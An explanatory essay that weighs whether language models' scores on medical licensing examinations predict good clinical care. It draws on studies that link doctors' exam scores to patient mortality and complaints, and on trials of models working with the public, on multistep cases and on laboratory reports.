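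In *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on pairs of medical questions, one with answer options and one without. According to their preprint, *It is Too Many Options* (2025), the models' scores fell by 39 points on average without the options, and people's scores fell by 22. People's loss was therefore more than half as large as the models'.

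The other 17 points are harder to dismiss, and accounting for guessing may make the difference more striking. Weaker candidates guess more often, so they have more to lose when the options are removed. By the usual formula, someone who scores 60 percent on four-option questions gets about 13 of those points from lucky guesses, while someone who scores 80 percent gets about 7. If the people in this study started with lower scores than the models, they should have lost more points from no longer being able to guess, yet they lost fewer points overall.

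The researchers also showed the three models only the options, without the questions. They scored 6.7 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o got 37 percent. When the researchers hid both the questions and the options, the models' scores were close to zero, as they should be.

A model that scores 47 percent on the altered Polish questions hasn't failed the Polish examination, because the 60 percent pass mark was set for the original format. A panel setting a mark for open questions would expect fewer right answers from a borderline graduate. If such a graduate scored 60 percent with options and lost 22 points without them, as people did in the study by Singh and colleagues, the equivalent mark would be about 38 percent. On the American licensing questions without options, eleven of the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above that, and the twelfth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored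 35 percent. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different questions and markers, but on these figures most of the models would still pass even with a fall of 30 points or more.

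## What passing predicts about practice

Altering examination questions can show whether a score reflects medical knowledge, but not whether that knowledge leads to good care. Researchers have tested this by matching doctors' old examination results with what later happened to their patients. For language models, they have relied on experiments with members of the public, longer clinical tasks and comparisons with working doctors.

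### Scores and deaths in hospital

The main American evidence is a Pennsylvania study in which Norcini and colleagues linked the USMLE scores of more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists to 196,881 hospital stays for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. When a doctor's average score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a patient dying in hospital were 5.5 percent lower. USMLE (2023) described this as further support for the examination's role in licensing and reported that patients of higher-scoring doctors also had shorter stays.

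A good hospital may attract high-scoring doctors and also save more patients for other reasons. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, therefore reanalysed the data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. The result was almost the same, with 6 percent lower odds of death for each standard deviation increase in exam score (95 percent interval 1 to 11 percent). The patients and doctors largely overlap with those in the first study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

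In that sample 2.7 percent of the patients died, so 6 percent lower odds means about 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. That would matter across a whole health system, but it is too small to tell us much about any one doctor. Abulela and colleagues attributed 5 percent of the variation in mortality to doctors and 12 percent to hospitals. By their estimates, the examination score accounts for only about 2 percent of the doctors' share. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17 percent lower odds of dying, about three times the reduction associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

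Specialist examinations show a similar pattern. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers older people. They adjusted for the hospital, so the comparison is roughly between doctors at the same hospital. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (interval 3 to 13 percent). Over 30 days the difference was 3.5 percent. Both differences come to about three deaths per 1,000 stays, because many more patients die within 30 days than within seven.

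Gray and colleagues also studied the ratings that supervisors give trainees during residency. Doctors with high ratings had no better results than those with low ratings on any outcome in the study. The examination predicted patient survival better than the ratings did. This is perhaps the most surprising result in this literature and the most useful one for defending written tests.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies these specialists, reported another 8 percent difference in seven-day mortality, between patients of doctors in the top and bottom quarters on a test taken by doctors already in practice. The patients' stays came from the two years before the test, so this is evidence that good doctors know more, but not strictly that a score predicts later patient outcomes.

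Nobody can assign examination scores to doctors at random, so all these differences could have other causes. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) argues that residency programmes choose trainees partly by their USMLE scores. A slightly higher score can therefore lead to a better residency, better training and a better job, and these may explain the lower mortality. The blogger suspects that the prestige of a doctor's medical school, or even the average income where the doctor was born, would also predict mortality. Gray and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, which accounts for differences in jobs but not in training.

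### Complaints

Mortality mostly reflects the treatment of very sick people, while complaints cover more of what patients care about. A Canadian study of complaints shows that the kind of examination matters. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and were then licensed in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had investigated and upheld 696 complaints against them, and 17 percent of the doctors had at least one upheld complaint.

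The doctors had also taken the written examination, the MCCQE Part I, which then had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 short clinical cases. For each part, the table shows how much higher the rate of upheld complaints was for a doctor who scored two standard deviations lower, with 95 percent intervals.

| Part of the examinations | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
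|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | +25% (3 to 50) | +29% (−8 to 80) |
| Written clinical cases | +51% (25 to 84) | +77% (25 to 156) |
| Communication with simulated patients | +38% (18 to 62) | +38% (3 to 86) |
| Taking a history and examining simulated patients | −2% (−17 to 16) | 0% (−26 to 35) |

The clinical cases, which asked only about decisions where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes, were the best predictor, even though that part was short and its scores were much noisier than the multiple-choice scores. The intervals overlap, so part of the advantage may be due to chance. The Medical Council of Canada dropped these cases in 2025 and kept the multiple-choice questions, which in this study predicted complaints about quality of care too weakly to rule out chance. A language model that answers only multiple-choice questions is also taking the less predictive part.

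A doctor's specialty and sex were more strongly associated with complaints than any of these scores. After adjustment, surgeons had 2.4 times the complaint rate of medical specialists, and men had 1.6 times the rate of women.

A newer study of family doctors in Alberta, *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024), reports that a score 100 points lower on the MCCQE Part I raises the odds of an upheld complaint by 60 percent. The researchers added 100 increases of 0.6 percent, but these increases compound, so their model implies about 80 percent. Both figures are shaky because only 38 of the 539 doctors had an upheld complaint and the model used eight predictors.

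*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked doctors' results in two postgraduate examinations to the sanctions they later received, and found that doctors with poor results were more likely to be sanctioned.

Supervisors' ratings predict patient complaints better than they predict mortality. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 doctors and found that those whose supervisors had rated their professionalism and communication below the target for graduation were more likely to receive complaints in their first year after training. A hospital hiring a new specialist can therefore use both examination scores and supervisors' ratings, which seem to predict different failures. For a language model, it has only the examination score.

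### The doctors nobody can observe

The ideal study would compare doctors just above the pass mark with doctors just below it, but almost nobody below it is allowed to practise. Abulela and colleagues could include only doctors who had passed all three USMLE Steps, and they point out that leaving out low scorers probably makes the link between scores and mortality look weaker than it is. They did not test whether mortality changes at any particular score.

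The Canadian cohort includes a rare group, 52 doctors who got a licence without ever passing the clinical skills examination, which was new at the time. But at the average rate, they would have had only about ten upheld complaints during the study, too few for a useful comparison. Scores on the written cases don't suggest a sudden jump in complaints either. Complaints rose steadily as scores fell from 600 to 450, on a scale with an average of 500, and showed no clear pattern below that.

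The evidence from doctors supports a gradual relationship between exam scores and patient deaths. If the Pennsylvania trend continues in a straight line down to two standard deviations below average, which is roughly the pass mark for Step 2, about 3.0 percent of patients would die under a doctor with that score, compared with 2.7 percent under a doctor with an average score. This modest gap applies to doctors who have finished medical school and residency.

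### When the public asks the questions

Examination questions come with the relevant facts already selected. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized Oxford study that measured how much this helps. It tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ on medical scenarios. Given the written scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. The researchers then had 1,298 members of the public work through scenarios. Those who talked to one of the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group without a model.

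The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but the person's final answer did not include it. The models also failed to ask for details that people had left out. The users were partly responsible, but a doctor is expected to get the necessary information from the same people.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Sivanathan and colleagues doubt this and cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patients gave a complete history, the models made the right diagnosis 97.5 percent of the time. When the patients gave only a fifth of the information, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent with full information. The danger is that a patient may not mention that a headache peaked within seconds, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain.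 Eight of the 13 authors are affiliated with Atman Labs, an AI company, and their article argues for a position, but the test results are consistent with the Oxford result.

### Whole cases and laboratory reports

Treating a patient usually takes several correct decisions in a row, even when all the facts are supplied. In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) used 189 cases from China's medical licensing examination, each with two to four questions, for a total of 473. They counted a case as solved only if the model answered every question about that patient correctly.

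| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Whole cases expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Most of the steep fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that gets 90 percent of questions right will get three in a row right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the last column shows that the models did about as well as this calculation predicts. The study couldn't have detected a model contradicting its own earlier diagnosis, because the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation.

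By the same arithmetic, a person who gets 60 percent of these questions right, the Chinese pass mark, would be expected to solve only about 29 percent of the whole cases. GPT-4o solved more than twice as many. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-3B, got 74.4 percent of the questions right, well above the pass mark, and solved 48.1 percent of the cases. Licensing new doctors on figures like these is acceptable only if someone else checks their work.

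*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the examination format. Physicians in China wrote 1,536 items at three levels, and ten systems answered them. Each system's score is the share of available points it earned, with a maximum of 1, and any answer that contained a dangerous error earned no points.

| Level | Items | What the system received | Range of scores |
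|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A case, the clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A real laboratory report with little context and no stated problem | 0.182 to 0.447 |

On the guideline questions, the best and worst systems were only seven questions apart. On the laboratory reports, the systems had to notice for themselves what was wrong with the patient. They earned 77 percent of the points for picking out the important information but only 16 percent for recommendations.

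Zhao and colleagues warn against blaming difficulty alone for the drop from 0.98 to about 0.3. The first level is multiple choice, while the other two require free text, which is graded against physicians' checklists of many small points. Part of the checklist for laboratory reports gives credit for stating the applicable rule and naming a source for it, and the systems earned 17 percent of those points. A consultant who gave the right advice without citing the guideline would lose points there too. Longer answers also scored higher because they had more chances to cover items on the checklist. The systems rarely made the dangerous errors the physicians had listed, so they lost most of their points through omissions.

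Even if these objections hold, the first-level knowledge scores were useless for choosing between systems. All ten systems were almost perfect on that level, but on the laboratory reports the best earned more than twice as many points as the worst.

### Evidence in the models' favour

Models have done well in some comparisons with working doctors. Sivanathan and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about the models, report that OpenAI's o1 diagnosed real emergency department cases better than attending physicians, who are fully trained specialists. The model, which reasons at length before answering, did better at every stage of the patient's visit that the researchers compared. The assessors did not know which diagnoses came from o1.

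This test is much closer to practice than a licensing exam, and the physicians the model beat were far above any pass mark. However, the model was not significantly better than the physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It also worked from clinicians' notes, even at the first stage, so someone had already questioned the patient and decided what to record. The result supports using such a model for a second opinion on a clinician's notes more than it supports letting one question patients alone.

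Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, combined 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies to estimate each model's general level of clinical performance. Each study tests a few models on its own task, so a high score may only mean that the task was easy. To allow for this, they used a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical method that estimates each model's level while adjusting for the type of task, the source of the data and how the study marked the answers. By their estimates, several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched or exceeded the average doctor.

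But 66 percent of the results they counted as clinical performance came from multiple-choice questions, and 39 percent came from quizzes or specialist board examinations. The finding that GPT-4 performs like a doctor therefore largely means that it passes examinations like a doctor. The estimates for individual models are also rough, since the average task covered fewer than four models. The small Llama 3.1 8B reached the minimum threshold for human-level performance but the much larger Llama 3 70B did not, and Kim and Yoon advise caution about the Llama 3.1 8B result.

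One study found a rank correlation of 0.59 between models' scores on MedQA and their results on other medical tasks. The correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for managing a patient's care as a whole and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical texts. The link between scores and practice weakens as the work becomes less like an examination. It is probably weaker still among models that all score above 90 percent, because their scores differ so little.

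### If it is enough for a doctor

Suppose a regulator allows a graduate who scored 62 percent to treat patients but refuses a model that scored 95 percent on the same exam. The regulator has already decided how much knowledge is enough, and the model has more. To justify the refusal, the regulator has to name a difference that matters to patients, beyond the fact that the model is a machine.

The evidence on doctors gives defenders of the model several arguments. Doctors with higher scores tend to have fewer patients die, and the model scores higher than nearly any doctor. The model obviously lacks years of supervised training, but Gray and colleagues found that supervisors' ratings did not predict which doctors' patients would survive. Health systems also accept candidates at the pass mark every year, though such candidates would get most multistep cases at least partly wrong. For a patient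 who can't get an appointment, the alternative to the model may be no advice at all.

One reply is that the pass mark presupposes clinical training and supervision, which a model with only a score lacks. The ratings in the study by Gray and colleagues don't refute this. All 6,898 doctors had completed residency, so the study compared doctors rated good or mediocre in the same training and couldn't show what happens to the patients of someone with no training.

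This reply is weaker for a model that scores 95 percent. A graduate who scores 62 percent needs supervision partly because they lack more than a third of the knowledge the exam tested, and a strong model has few gaps of that kind. The model's defenders can also offer to supervise it, but whether supervision works needs testing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where a model advised clinicians. Its advice was actively harmful in 7.8 percent of encounters, and the clinicians followed it at least in part in 59 percent of those, although follow-up confirmed no harm to patients. A fair verdict would also require knowing how often the clinicians make harmful decisions without the model. Still, supervision evidently doesn't catch everything. Supervisors learn a junior's weak spots, which may be harder with a model that sounds equally confident when it is wrong.

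The other reply is that researchers measured the link between scores and practice in people. A person who does well on a licensing examination has usually worked hard, paid attention on the wards and got into a good training programme. Any of these might be what helps patients, and the score might only reflect them. A model can get the same score without any of them, and may miss different questions from a graduate with that score. The Pennsylvania trend comes from 1,744 doctors, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for a model.

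This reply applies equally to higher scores, because if the relationship between score and care is unknown for models, it is as unknown at 95 percent as at 62. In the Oxford study, the models on their own gave the right answer in 94.9 percent of the scenarios, but people using them did no better than people without them. More knowledge could have raised the models' score by at most about five points, and it would probably have helped their users very little.

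The reply shows that an examination score leaves open how well a model would do in practice, not that the model would do badly. Researchers can find out by testing models at the work itself, as in the emergency department comparison. If a trial showed that patients did as well with a model as with a doctor, the model's examination score would no longer matter much, even if the model had failed the examination. Few such trials exist. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, up to late 2025, that found 19 prospective randomized trials using real-world data.
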